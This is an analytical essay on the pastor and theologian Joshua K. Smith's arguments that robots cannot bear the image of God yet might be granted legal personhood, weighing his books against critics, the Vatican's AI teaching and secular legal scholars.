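# Joshua K. Smith on the Image of God, Human Uniqueness and Machine Persons

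## Who Joshua K. Smith is and what the image of God means

Joshua K. Smith is an American pastor and theologian who believes that no robot can bear the image of God, the likeness to their creator that the Bible says humans have. He also believes that the law should recognise some robots as persons, mainly because he expects this to protect people.

Kirkus Reviews (2021) called the argument of Smith's first book paradoxical because it treats legal personhood for robots as the best way to advocate for human rights. Much of the paradox goes away because "person" has several meanings and Smith applies only some of them to robots, though it is harder to say whether all of it does.

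### Career and books

In U.S. Catholic's *AI isn’t all doom and gloom, says this theologian* (July 2023), Smith recalled that he left high school wanting to program industrial robots, but few courses existed and his background put them out of reach. He joined the military mainly to get to college. In the military, he worked with the Phalanx, a semi-autonomous, radar-guided gun that can track incoming missiles and fire on them with little human input. He saw people treat this machine as a colleague well before he had a theory about whether they should. A crew forms bonds with such a machine, he said, "because it becomes part of your team", and he thinks the same of bomb-disposal robots.

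Smith studied the theory during his doctorate at Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary, a Southern Baptist school in Missouri. His dissertation criticised what he calls "robotic futurism" and warned of dehumanization, the treatment of people as less than human. On *The Future of You*, a podcast about identity and technology, he told Tracey Follows that he came to the subject by accident and that it is his "night job". His day job is as full-time pastor of a Southern Baptist church in Mississippi. The *KLC Research Hubs* page also lists him and Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist, as chairs of the technology group at the Kirby Laing Centre, a centre for public theology in Cambridge.

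Smith's upbringing in the American South also matters to the argument. In the guest post *Are Robots Racist?*, he recalls people telling him that Black and white Americans were biologically different and should not date. When he began to read about robots and personhood, the case against robot rights sounded familiar. He singles out two lines, "They are not like us" and "Humans alone are made in the image of God", as echoes of the defence of slavery. Smith himself affirms something very close to the second line, so the charitable reading is that he objects to people using the doctrine to close a discussion, not to the doctrine itself.

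*Robotic Persons* (Smith, 2021) is written for evangelicals, the Protestants who put the Bible's authority and personal conversion at the centre of faith. It covers robots in work, war and sex, and proposes legal personhood for robots to protect human dignity. A hobbyist blogger's response, *Robotic Persons V* (2022), sets out the practical chapters with page-numbered quotations. Smith argues that God gave Adam work in Eden, before the disobedience that brought the curse of toil, so work is part of what humans are for and handing it to machines diminishes their dignity. The blogger replies that machines might take over the toil and leave people the work they want to do, and thinks Smith accepts drudgery too readily. The reply is fair, but it offers little to people whose only paid work was the toil.

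According to the blogger, Smith argues that in war, robots would lack a soldier's conscience and inhibitions, and that an army that buys them tells its soldiers they are the inferior product. Kirkus Reviews found a milder view in the same book, where Smith allows that AI might "minimize collateral damage" and bring medical aid to combat zones. These views are compatible. In the chapters on both work and war, Smith worries that once a machine replaces a person in some role, other people start to value that person no more than the machine.

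Smith's second book, *Robot Theology* (2022), is shorter and broader than his first. It introduces Christians to the ethics of AI and robotics and asks them to help build technology for good. In his review, *A Handbook for Christian Engagement with AI*, Joel Wentz lists personhood, rights, friendship and race among the topics the book covers in some 130 pages, and thinks its brevity is its main weakness. John Reader (2022), reviewing it for the William Temple Foundation, reports four tests that Smith would apply to any technology: it must not conflict with God's moral law, it must promote love as Christians understand it, it must foster stewardship of creation, and it must not oppress liberty or conscience. Reader wanted more philosophy and less reliance on the Bible alone. In *Violent Tech* (2023), Smith turned to the union of violence and technology, from American military research to video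 games and just war theory.

There is less on record after that. The latest listed episode of Smith's podcast, *The Dolores Project*, on which he interviewed both defenders and sceptics of robot rights, is from May 2023. That August Preston Sprinkle, in *Will AI Kill Us All or Help Us Write Better Sermons?*, introduced him as "somewhat hopeful" about AI, provided regulators take care. A year later a Joshua Smith, very probably the same man, published a book chapter. Smith (2024), in *About Faith, Technology, and the Ethics of AI*, explains why religious communities belong in debates on AI ethics, and the abstract mentions neither personhood nor the image of God. His arguments on those two subjects therefore date from 2021 to 2023, before most people had used conversational AI for long, so he was mostly forecasting when he wrote about machines that people would regard as friends.

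### Robotic futurism and the evangelical late start

Smith uses "robotic futurism" to mean, roughly, the expectation that humanlike robots will take over what people now do, together with the research that this expectation drives. Amy DeBaets (2012) used the phrase before Smith's book, in the subtitle of her Emory University doctoral dissertation, *The Robot as Person*.

Smith finds both fear and hope in discussions of the future of machines. In the U.S. Catholic interview, he associated fear with Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and hope with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who promises an end to poverty and injustice. Smith regards both outlooks as religious in form because they describe where history is going and what will save or ruin us. Theologians call that subject eschatology, and it is one reason he thinks they have standing to speak about robots.

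Smith complains that evangelicals had hardly spoken on the subject because they assumed such machines were too far off to matter. By his count, no evangelical body published a position on AI until a Southern Baptist agency did so in 2019. Kirkus Reviews cites another cause from the book, the long "cold war" between Christianity and science, which put many believers off the topic altogether.

There is some support for this. Some years before he reviewed Smith, Wentz, himself a pastor, attended a two-day meeting of ministry leaders in New England that spent about ten minutes on the future of AI. Some people declared robot persons impossible, others said that God was in control, and the meeting moved on. This is one anecdote, and there is at least one counterexample. *An Image of God for an Era of AI* (RealClearReligion, 2025) describes an ethics course its writer taught at the Southern Baptist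 Theological Seminary nearly twenty years earlier, with a question about AI in the final exam. Students had to imagine a future pastor visited by Aiden, a boy from the church's summer programme who is an artificially intelligent cyborg and wants to repent and become a Christian.

So the question had reached at least one Southern Baptist classroom long before Smith wrote. Other Christian scholars had also written about it. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist who later appeared on Smith's podcast, published *In Our Image* in 2002. The complaint is most accurate about what evangelicals had published, and it no longer describes what they preach. Tim Higgins's *AI Has a God Problem* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preaches that "AI wants to be God" and hears more anxiety about AI from his congregation than about war or the economy.

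### The image of God

The doctrine of the image of God, which theologians often call by its Latin name, *imago Dei*, rests on a few lines at the start of the Bible. Genesis 1:27 reads, in the King James translation, "So God created man in his own image". In the verse before it, God links the image with dominion over fish, birds and cattle. In Genesis 9:6, God gives the image as the reason murder is wrong. Christians have drawn from these verses the belief that every human life has a worth that does not depend on the person's achievements or failures.

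None of the verses defines the image. *Robotic Persons IV* (2022), the blogger's post on this part of Smith's first book, points out that Scripture doesn't list conditions for bearing the image, and concludes that the text leaves open who else might bear it. Smith does not draw that conclusion, but he also addresses the lack of a definition. He sorts attempts to define the image into three families, a classification the blogger calls the most worthwhile part of the book.

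On the substantive reading, the image of God is a property that humans have, usually reason, though other candidates are speech, empathy, love, and knowledge of right and wrong. AI challenges this reading more than any other. If the image is reason, then a machine that reasons has a claim to it. Anyone who denies this must either show that the machine's reasoning is of the wrong kind or choose another property, which engineers may later give to machines too.

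The reading also implies that a program that proves theorems would be nearer to God than a newborn, who cannot follow an argument, or an adult who will never be able to. Smith quotes the theologian John Kilner, who warns that those who score lowest on the chosen scale come to seem "least worthy of respect and protection".

On the functional reading, the image of God is a role. God appoints humans to represent him in creation, much as a king appoints an ambassador. An ambassador who offends his hosts still holds the office until his king recalls him, and a human who rules creation badly, or is too ill to rule at all, still bears the image. Suppose a city puts a machine in charge of its reservoirs, and the machine manages them better than any engineer had. On this reading, its performance would not make it an image-bearer, because its post comes from the city and not from God. Nothing in Genesis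 settles whether humans can pass their own commission on to something they have built, as an ambassador might send a deputy.

On the relational reading, the image lies in the relationship between God and humans. In one version, both parties must take part, as in a friendship, so a person who cannot or will not respond to God might lose the image. In the other, the relationship is like a parent's bond with a newborn, which the parent's love creates without the child having to do anything. Smith favours this second version, along with the functional reading, because both rest on God's purpose rather than human performance.

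Each version gives a different way to decide whether a machine that converses bears the image. Aiden, the cyborg in the exam question, says everything a convert should say. If the image requires a response to God, the pastor has to decide whether Aiden is addressing God or only producing the right words, using the same signs he uses with any other child. If the image depends on God's own stance, neither Aiden's words nor any test of the machine can settle the matter, because the question is whether God has taken that stance toward machines. Believers would have to look to revelation, and in Genesis only humans are made in God's image.

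### Moral agents, moral patients and legal persons

A being can lack God's image and still matter morally, and the law can protect things that have no moral standing of their own. Smith's position depends on both points, so it relies on some distinctions that philosophers and lawyers draw without theology.

A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally. Most adults are both. A dog is a moral patient but not a moral agent, so it isn't morally responsible for stealing food, but a man who beats it for doing so wrongs it.

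Smith's use of "agent" changes between his first and second books. While arguing in the first that sex robots should be able to refuse, he wrote that full humanlike consciousness "is irrelevant for being considered a moral agent", a line that *Robotic Persons V* quotes. A year later, by Reader's account of the second book, he warned that crediting robots with moral agency risks devaluing humans. There he holds that a social robot, one built to interact with people in ways they find social, never needs to be an agent or have an inner life. It deserves moral consideration because mistreating it may morally injure the human. The robot is therefore a moral patient only indirectly, since the harm that counts is the harm to the human.

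Natural rights are rights a being has because of what it is, regardless of what any government decides. For example, a newborn has a right not to be killed, even where the law permits it. Smith ties such rights to creation by God, and his wording excludes machines. *Robotic Persons IV* quotes his statement, from his second page, that "only humans created by God are endowed with natural rights".

A state grants legal personhood and can make it as narrow as it likes. A company can own property and be sued, but nobody considers dissolving it murder. In the U.S. Catholic interview, Smith gave the examples of a river that the law protects from pollution and the Starship delivery robot, which has some of a pedestrian's rights so that it can use the sidewalk. In his review of the philosopher David Gunkel's *Person, Thing, Robot*, Smith (2023) restates Gunkel's point that legal personhood depends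 on recognition by a governing authority, not on a set of properties. He also notes that the Latin *persona* meant a character or role.

That older meaning explains why Smith uses "person" for much more than "human being", which can be misleading. He told U.S. Catholic that a person is "a character within a story". Reader lists four forms of personhood from the second book. A moral person acts morally and is therefore also a moral patient. This definition fits adults but excludes dogs. A psychological person is sentient, can suffer and has intentions. A legal person can be a subject of law or exercise rights, and a relational person is one because of the part it plays in somebody's life.

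Smith expects household robots that help with the dishes and the homework. On his account, such a robot would not be a psychological person, since he describes what goes on inside these machines as "just computation". A legislature could still make it a legal person at any time. He thinks families will make it a relational person without asking anyone's permission, much as they already do with dogs.

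## Why Smith says robots cannot bear God's image

Smith denies outright that robots can bear God's image, but his reasons vary in strength. The strongest follows from his view that the image rests on God's purpose, and it does not depend on predictions about what machines will be able to do. He also offers some such predictions, a claim about souls, and a warning that humanlike robots distort the image in people.

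### The argument from purpose

Smith rejects the substantive reading because, as Kilner warns, it ranks people. Kilner lists four scales for ranking them: "reason, righteousness, rulership, relationship". The last two apply to the functional and relational readings, since a person can do better or worse at carrying out the role or responding to God. Kilner's warning covers any reading that allows such differences, so Smith needs versions of those two readings in which performance doesn't count.

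Smith finds support in the way Jesus treated outcasts. He writes that God cares about "personhood as the basis of relationships and not the product of those relationships".

By the same reasoning, if humans bear the image whatever abilities they lack, a robot cannot gain it through its abilities. Genesis gives God's purpose for humans, whereas a robot gets its purpose from the people who build it. In a passage that *Robotic Persons IV* quotes, Smith concludes that robots will be made "in the image of humans, not in the image of God".

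Smith also predicts that robots "will not think like humans nor desire things that humans desire", but his argument doesn't need this prediction and would be better without it. If thought and desire don't give humans God's image, a robot that thought and desired exactly as we do would be no closer to having it. The blogger replies that nobody can know if the prediction is true until a roboticist succeeds in building such a robot or the field runs out of ideas, and suspects Smith of assuming that no algorithm could, for instance, appreciate art.

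The Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* calls this sort of mistake "commensurability", which means putting humans and AI on one scale. Technologists do it when they predict that AI will supersede us. The essay argues that Christian critics do it too when they strain to prove that AI doesn't really understand or create.

Even without the prediction, the argument from purpose has a gap. It shows that engineers can't confer the image by skill, but not that God would never give it to something engineers had made. Smith told U.S. Catholic that God supplies the ideas behind technology as a "common grace", a theologian's term for gifts that God gives to believers and unbelievers alike. Robots therefore have some place in God's purposes, but so do ploughs, which nobody thinks bear the image. Smith can defend the weaker claim that Christians have no reason to believe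 a robot bears the image, but not the claim that it cannot. A pastor would probably act the same way on either claim.

### Souls

Smith also writes that robots "will never be able to satisfy the conditions necessary to be human persons", by which he means having a soul. In *Robotic Persons III*, the same blogger, writerofminds (2022), describes him as a dualist, someone who believes that humans have an immaterial part distinct from the body.

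The claim concerns only human persons. Smith accepts that there are other kinds of persons, such as angels and demons, so this argument does not rule out that a robot with no human soul might be a person of another kind.

"Never" is hard to justify, because someone who can't detect a soul in a human can't confirm that a robot lacks one. Elsewhere in the book, while arguing that a robot need not be conscious to refuse sex, Smith calls the debate on mind "elusive" and says the same of "the immaterial soul". He then asks, in a line from *Robotic Persons V*, why society should require consciousness of machines when it cannot measure it in humans.

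Smith's confidence must therefore come from doctrine. Many Christians have believed that God gives each soul directly. If they are right, no engineer can make a soul, which supports Smith's view, but God could still give one to a machine. To rule that out, Smith would need to know that God intends souls for humans alone, so he would be relying on the argument from purpose again.

The soul argument also fits poorly with the rest of his case, because a soul is something humans have. If having a soul gave humans the image, that would be a substantive reading, though it wouldn't rank people, since no one has more of a soul than anyone else.

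### How a robot could distort the image

Smith thinks robots can harm the image of God in humans just by resembling them. "The more robots become like humans, the less humans image God properly," he writes, adding that humans "in their form and function must be unique in God's economy", or God's ordering of the world. The blogger admits to possibly misunderstanding Smith, but says this "stinks of pride" and complains that, for Smith, other image-bearers would only encroach on humanity's special status.

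Smith's argument also has a logical problem. If the image rests on God's intent, nothing people build can affect it. A commenter on the blog post saw a contradiction between Smith's claim that robots could never be like us and his claim that they would make us less unique by being like us. The commenter compared this to arguing that a house can't burn down because the fire would destroy what is in it.

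The most charitable answer is that the distortion affects how people see the image and live it out, but not the image itself. This is an interpretation, and Smith does not put it this way. Forged banknotes do similar harm. Good forgeries leave genuine notes unchanged but make shopkeepers doubt them. Crude forgeries don't have that effect, which would explain why Smith worries about robots coming close to humanity. A forgery does this harm without being the real thing, so robots could also fall short of humanity and still lower its standing.

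The blogger offers a similar reading in the comments, in which people get used to treating robots and humans as the same kind of thing, notice a flaw in the robots, and assume that humans have it too. A nurse who worked all day among robots whose cries of pain meant nothing might begin to hear her patients' cries as meaningless too.

Some of Smith's wording fits this interpretation. In "image God properly" he uses "image" as a verb, for something a person can do badly while still holding the role. On the same page he warns against people who "subcontract out their telos", or purpose, to robots. Parents who leave a machine to comfort their child are still parents, but they have stopped fulfilling part of a parent's purpose. In 2023 Smith told U.S. Catholic that AI will never be human, "but that doesn't mean that it won't fool us".

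His demand for uniqueness fits less well. Billions of people share the image without diluting it, so it isn't obvious why another kind of bearer would dilute it. The charitable reading also makes the distortion claim a psychological one, so evidence could count against it. The blogger expects that teaching people how robots differ from humans would prevent most of the harm. If so, Smith has reason to ask for honest labels and good schooling, but not to want robots kept unlike us.

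### Copies, children and deputies

The blogger accepts Smith's view that God's image depends on purpose but still thinks robots could bear it. A photograph of a photograph of John Doe is still an image of John Doe. The blogger argues that, in the same way, if God made humans in his image and humans make robots in theirs, robots bear God's image indirectly.

James McGrath, a Christian theologian, reaches a similar conclusion in his essay "Robots, Rights, and Religion", which the blogger quotes. He starts from Genesis, where Adam and Eve have children in their own image. He argues that we do the same when we make AI in our likeness ("and what other pattern do we have?"), and that what we make is "thus indirectly in the image of God, whatever that may mean". In a passage in Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?*, he predicts that churches will divide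 over such beings, with some denominations seeing no reason to welcome androids and others making room for them, as they have for every category of human.

The photograph argument fails on Smith's premises because a photograph passes on a resemblance, and he denies that resemblance is what counts. Similarly, a picture of an ambassador has no diplomatic standing, even if it is a good likeness.

McGrath's version is harder to answer, because children bear the image even though their parents made them. Smith can reply that God's purpose in Genesis covers humankind as a whole. God tells the first humans to multiply in the verse after he creates them, so a child belongs to the family that received the commission. A robot doesn't, even if it closely resembles us.

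This reply creates a problem for Smith's phrase "in the image of humans". If "image" means resemblance in that phrase, he uses the word in a different sense than he does for God and humans. If it means purpose, then humans have appointed robots to represent them, which is nearly what the blogger proposes.

The blogger suggests that humans could appoint robots as their own ambassadors to the rest of existence, or design them to relate to us as we relate to God. Smith fears that people will hand their purpose over to machines, but the blogger asks whether handing it on might be part of that purpose. A creature made in its maker's image might be expected to make things in its own image, and nothing in the Bible forbids it. Christian Evidence's *Robots and religion* (2017) summarises both sides of this dispute. One side holds that God gives humans personhood and they cannot pass it on, and the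 other that God works through humans as co-creators.

Smith's premises give him a partial answer. A deputy appointed by an ambassador acts for the ambassador, and acts for the king only if the king's terms allow it. Robots could therefore hold real authority from humans without bearing God's image, and Smith could easily accept this. He even writes that there may be room to extend personhood to "not only what God created but also what humans create", a line the blogger admires. This doesn't contradict his view of the image, because he is talking there about personhood. But his answer is only partial, because he can't show from Genesis that God's terms exclude deputies.

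Humans also may never have been the only image-bearers. The blogger cites Michael Heiser, a writer on the Bible's supernatural beings, for the view that angels represent God in the spiritual realm as humans do in the physical one.

### The Vatican's firmer boundary

Catholic teaching puts the boundary in human nature. The fullest statement of this is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture. It calls intelligence "an essential aspect" of how God made humans in his image. The Vatican means much more by intelligence than solving problems, though its wording resembles the reading Smith rejects. It counts loving, choosing and desiring as part of human rationality, along with the bodily functions related to them. Its account also includes stewardship of the earth and communion with God.

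It also holds that this capacity belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", which largely answers Kilner. On this account, a man who has never been able to reason still has a rational nature, but something impedes its use. Smith's objection therefore works against readings that measure performance, but not against this one.

The Vatican holds that machines perform tasks but do not think. It criticises the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, because the test measures only responses, not what produces them. In the Vatican's view, human understanding develops through the body, feelings and the company of others, and is directed towards truth and ultimately God, while AI stays within a "logical-mathematical framework". Near the end of the note, in a paragraph that Inside the Vatican reproduces in *Letter #20,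 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), the Vatican warns against giving AI "undue worth". It cites the Book of Wisdom's teaching that an idol's maker is better than the idol because he has life and it never did.

The Vatican draws a firmer boundary than Smith does because it bases the boundary on what humans and machines are. It holds that body and soul form a single nature in a human being, and that a machine has no such nature, whatever it can do. Smith says only that God chose humans for a role, a choice the blogger calls arbitrary. The Vatican can add that God gave humans a nature suited to that role.

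But some of its supporting evidence could become outdated. The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, and that it lacks a physical body. A robot has a body of a kind, and one that spent twenty years in a family would have something like a personal history. The Vatican could still deny that the robot had a soul, but could point to fewer visible differences. Smith's argument from purpose doesn't have this weakness.

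Like Smith, Leo XIV (2026) seeks to safeguard "the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter that carries more authority than a note from Vatican offices. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, credits Leo with "measured judgments" on the promises and risks of the technology. Hatch (2026), in *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas*, observes that the subject of a pope's first encyclical often marks his papacy.

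### Unique in function

In his first book, Smith wanted humans to be unique in both "form and function". A year later, by Reader's account of *Robot Theology*, he held that humans are unique in function but not ontologically distinct (a different kind of being). Reader also reports that Smith partly blames belief in human exceptionalism, along with the doctrine of the image of God, for how little theologians have written about people and robots. In his 2023 review of Gunkel, Smith complained that binary thinking "embeds artificial dichotomies".

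It is hard to tell how far Smith's view moved. If humans have souls and robots never will, they are surely different kinds of being, and Reader doesn't mention Smith retracting that claim. In the U.S. Catholic interview, Smith still said that humans have moral rights from birth because they are human, and that a newly made robot is in a different position. There is little evidence to go on, but he probably stopped relying on the difference in being without ever denying it.

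Reader thinks the new position needs a fuller philosophy. He suggests distributed agency, the idea that people and things act together and no single part is the agent. The Phalanx gun that Smith worked with is a fair example. Programmers, radar, gun and crew stop a missile together, and it may be pointless to ask which of them did it. Smith gives robots moral consideration because mistreating them may harm humans, and Reader suspects that Smith has kept "a watered-down version of human exceptionalism".

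That suspicion is correct, but Reader's alternative would create problems for Smith. If agency belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines, it becomes unclear who holds God's commission, or who must answer for a missile that hits an airliner. Reader's call for more philosophy is more convincing, because so much depends on what "function" means.

It could mean the tasks that humans do. If so, human uniqueness is disappearing. The Vatican granted in January 2025 that AI could surpass people at some data analysis, image recognition and medical diagnosis, and machines now do much other skilled work. Smith leans towards this meaning in his remarks on labour. He writes that Christ "did not come to make humanity's work easier or less painful", and he thinks the extra leisure that automation brings should disturb evangelicals. But if people image God by doing tasks, then the retired and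 the bedridden do it less well than the employed, and Kilner's objection applies to Smith himself. The reader who commented on the blog asked whether a monk is less of a person because he doesn't plough a field.

Function could instead mean the office that God gave humans, which a machine can't take over however capable it is. But an office with no work attached is only a title, and Smith clearly wants more than that. Humans could still have the duty of answering to God for the world even if machines ran most of it, just as an ambassador answers to his king for dispatches his staff wrote. Smith could adopt this view without changing his premises. It would also give him a better reason to worry about automation than the loss of tasks, because people can hold an office without exercising it, as a doctor does when she signs a diagnostic system's recommendations without reading them.

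## Whether robots should be legal persons

If robots cannot bear God's image, as Smith believes, then nothing in their nature gives them a claim on the law. He still wants some of them to be legal persons, in order to protect people. In *Robotic Persons*, he argues that giving "qualified" robots legal personhood, by which he means legal rights, responsibility and accountability, "will serve as a bulwark against dehumanization".

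### The bulwark argument

Smith doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Robots will take over roles that people now fill, especially as workers, soldiers and sexual partners.
2. People will hold these robots cheap, because they can buy them, wear them out and replace them.
3. This contempt will pass to the humans who fill the same roles.
4. Legal status for robots will stop the contempt from spreading.

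The safest of these predictions is that robots will take over human roles. Smith told U.S. Catholic that buying a robotic arm for $100,000 and keeping one or two people to maintain it is cheaper than employing a whole staff for the same job. It is plausible that people will feel contempt for the machines, although they also grow fond of them, as Smith saw with the Phalanx gun. Psychologists would have to study whether contempt for a machine carries over to people.

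The weakest premise is that legal status will stop the contempt. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and few people feel any warmer towards them for it. Dogs are legally property, but people love them and cruelty laws protect them. Smith likes robot ethicist Kate Darling's proposal that we think of robots much as we think of animals, but that analogy supports a cruelty law for robots better than it supports personhood.

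Contempt for workers also has causes that changing the legal status of robots wouldn't affect. In his guest post on race, Smith writes that Amazon is already infamous for treating its workers like machines. A manager who does that is thinking about costs, and would have no reason to stop if robots became legal persons.

Smith's case for legal personhood is also in tension with his fear that robots distort the image of God in humans by resembling them, since calling robots persons makes them more like humans, at least in name. He could reply that nobody mistakes a company for a human being just because it is a legal person. But if the status is too weak to make robots seem human, it is probably also too weak to make anyone respect them.

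Smith seems to ask for less in his second book. By Reader's account, he argues for "negative rights and protections", or rights not to be treated in certain ways, where these might help people and the environment to flourish. Reader doesn't mention responsibility or accountability in his summary. If Smith did drop them, he was right to, because, as the National University of Singapore legal scholar Simon Chesterman warns, people would have an incentive to shield themselves by shifting risk onto artificial persons. Chesterman (2020) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that a wrongdoer can pay damages only if it can own property.

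Suppose a company registers each of its robots as a legal person and gives each one $500. If a robot breaks a pedestrian's hip and she sues it, she can collect only $500. That arrangement would do little to protect human dignity. Giving robots a right not to be smashed up doesn't carry the same risk, but it hardly requires calling them persons.

### A delivery robot as a person

In the second book, Smith lists moral, psychological, legal and relational persons. The Starship delivery robot, one of his examples, shows how much these kinds of person can differ.

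The robot isn't a moral person. It chooses its direction and speed, but on Smith's account it doesn't care whether its choices hurt anyone, so there is no point in blaming it. It isn't a psychological person either, because it doesn't feel or intend anything.

A delivery robot has a weak claim to be a legal person, although some legislators have treated such robots as pedestrians. Florida's traffic law gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must give way to actual pedestrians. The same law requires the robot's owner to carry liability insurance. But the robot has none of the powers that Chesterman says companies typically have, such as suing and making contracts. If a vandal kicks it over, its owner brings the claim. Legislators have applied pedestrian rules to a machine without making it a legal person, much as they apply many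 of the rules for drivers to cyclists without classing bicycles as cars. The river that Smith also mentions is a better example, since New Zealand has made a river a legal person.

The remaining kind of person is the relational person, which Smith describes as a character in a story. A student who says good morning to the same robot every day has given it a small part in her life, and that may be enough to make it a person in this sense. Her roommate, who just steps around the robot, has not given it a part in hers. Smith intends the idea to be broad. In the U.S. Catholic interview, he said that to be a person is to understand how we connect to our ancestors, to trees and animals, and to God.

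This explains why a robot might matter to somebody, but it gives a court little basis for deciding whether the robot is a legal person. Almost anything can be a character in someone's story, including a ship or a childhood home, and the same thing can be a character to one person but not to another. Smith therefore needs a separate argument to get from relational to legal personhood, and his main one is the bulwark argument.

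### The comparison with slavery

Smith also objects to robot servitude itself. Some arguments against robot rights remind him of the defence of slavery, and he rejects the view, which he attributes to several scholars, that robots should be slaves. He says we have no moral right to make "chattel slaves of anything or anyone", and that the wish to build things purely for forced service "says more about us than it does about them". He told U.S. Catholic that this wish is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and means forced labour.

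Smith denies that robot servitude is identical to chattel slavery, and he has to, because one of the lines that sounded familiar to him, "They are not like us", was a lie about enslaved people but is true of a delivery robot. It is no less true of the robot because slaveholders used the same words.

His statement from 2021 that only humans have natural rights makes the comparison more awkward. Slavery wronged the enslaved by violating rights they had as human beings. If robots have no such rights, making them work cannot wrong them in that way. The two positions are consistent if Smith objects to what mastery does to the master. A child who grows up giving orders to something that looks and talks like a servant may learn to enjoy giving them. The positions conflict if "anything or anyone" means that the robot itself has a claim not to serve, because that would be a natural right, one no legislature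 had given it.

Smith probably means the first, since he says we can learn about ourselves from our wish to build servants. But then the comparison has more emotional force than it should, because the worst thing about slavery was what it did to the slaves. Lawrence Solum, who wrote an early legal article on personhood for AI, also felt that refusing it might resemble a slaveholder's reasoning, but he rejected the comparison in the end, as Lisa Siraganian recounts in *Tool or Colleague?* (2026).

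The comparison even counts against part of Smith's first proposal. American slave law punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them nearly every right. A robot with legal responsibility but few rights would have a status uncomfortably like theirs.

### Whether a person needs a body

In 2021 Smith held that a person must have a body, which is why his first book is about robots rather than AI in general. He wrote that "Evangelicals and robotic futurists both agree that embodiment is critical" to personhood. writerofminds, who quotes the line, had never come across this agreement in a lifetime among evangelicals. The futurists don't agree that embodiment is critical either. Amy DeBaets, whom Smith cites on embodiment, criticised the more popular futurists for overrating the disembodied mind and treating it as the highest form of existence.

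An obvious Christian objection is that God is a person and has no body. Smith discusses God and embodiment only in relation to Christ, who took on flesh, but the blogger replies that something that *became* flesh was not flesh to begin with. Smith also claims that angels have material bodies, which other Christians dispute. Demons are even harder for him to explain, because he grants that they have "personal identity", yet in the Bible they enter and leave people.

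Smith could say that the rule applies only to persons that humans make, but he would need a reason. The blogger had to guess at his reasons and thought the best was that a program, unlike a robot, can run in many places at once, so a court might not know which copy was the person. That is a real difficulty, but it isn't decisive for legal personhood, because a company has no body either and the law identifies it by an entry in a register.

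Smith's second book is more open to disembodiment. Reader reports that Smith allows for "a qualified disembodied presence" and that he complains that Christians who disdain disembodiment have made an unholy alliance with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. This doesn't remove the requirement to have a body, because a worshipper who joins a service by video still has one, but it does make the requirement seem to fit poorly with his other views.

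Under the 2021 rule, a chatbot could never be a person, however well it conversed, but the same model might qualify if someone installed it in a household robot. This works against Smith's purpose. Much of the work that AI now does, such as writing code or answering customers, needs no body. If contempt passes from machines to people in the same roles, customer-service workers who type replies in a chat window are among the most exposed, because an angry customer can't tell them from bots. Excluding chatbots from personhood would leave these workers unprotected. Smith would do better to drop the requirement of a body, and nothing else in his case seems to depend on it.

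### Refusing personhood and extending it

The Southern Baptist statement of 2019 denies that technology should "be assigned a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". Smith welcomed the statement as a framework and asked pastors and philosophers to develop it. He could accept nearly all of this denial and still propose legal personhood for robots, because legal personhood does not imply human worth.

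The Southern Baptists' flat refusal has a practical advantage, though, because it is easier for a congregation to remember. Smith's position requires people to remember that a robot may be a legal or relational person but not a moral or psychological one. Most people who hear that a court has declared a robot a person won't stop to ask which kind.

Siraganian, who teaches comparative thought and literature at Johns Hopkins University, makes a secular case against legal personhood for AI. She starts with Christopher Stone's 1972 argument that trees and rivers should have standing, the right to have a court hear one's complaint. Stone wanted people to use a legal construction to protect something they valued, and he didn't claim that rivers have minds. Siraganian thinks recent advocates of AI personhood argue instead that the law should treat AI as having intentions because people deal with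 it as if it did.

Siraganian traces this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the best way to beat a chess program is to treat it as if it wanted to win. Dennett said that doing so didn't commit anyone to believing that the program really had desires. In *Tool or Colleague?*, Siraganian argues that Dennett sometimes blurred this point, and that legal theorists who borrow from him move from a useful pretence to a claim about what the machine is. Everyday language makes this easier, because we say that a robot "looks" and "draws" without first asking whether it can.

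Most of this doesn't apply to the bulwark argument, because it is Stone's kind of argument. Smith wants a legal construction for the sake of people. But he also says of household robots, "We'll never see these AI as less than persons in our story". If he offers that as a reason to change the law, and not just as a forecast, Siraganian's objection applies to him. She quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who said nothing can be both a tool and a colleague. Midgley's claim goes too far, because a sheepdog is both, and the Phalanx was both to its crew.

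David Gunkel rejects the choice between person and thing. In *Person, Thing, Robot*, he divides the debate into critics, who say that robots will never have the properties that make a person, and advocates, who say that they eventually will. Both sides assume that there is a list of such properties and that it should decide the matter. For centuries the law did not recognise slaves and women as full persons, as Chesterman notes, and this is some reason to distrust such lists. Gunkel also rejects a third option, which adapts the slave law of Greece and Rome to robots, because it risks repeating the injustices of colonialism.

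Smith is enthusiastic about all this. In his 2023 review he writes that there is "no better voice to heed" on the subject, and his only concern is that Western ways of thinking about persons are bad at self-examination. He also grants that the book ends without a solution. This gap matters more than he allows, because a judge hearing an injured pedestrian's case needs to know whom the pedestrian can sue. It is also hard to see how Smith could fully agree with Gunkel, since Smith separates humans, who have natural rights, from machines, which don't, and Gunkel wants to dismantle just that sort of division.

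DeBaets keeps the idea of a person and asks whether a robot could become one. In her 2012 dissertation, she asked what makes a being a "who" rather than a "what". She started from an embodied, relational existence in which a being learns and grows through dealing with others. No robot had that when she wrote, but she saw no reason why one never could, and she thought theology could help because theologians have long thought about persons who aren't human. She was interested in bodies because she was describing robots that would share the human condition, including its limits and failings. Smith seems to have kept her requirement for a body but not the project that gave her a reason for it.

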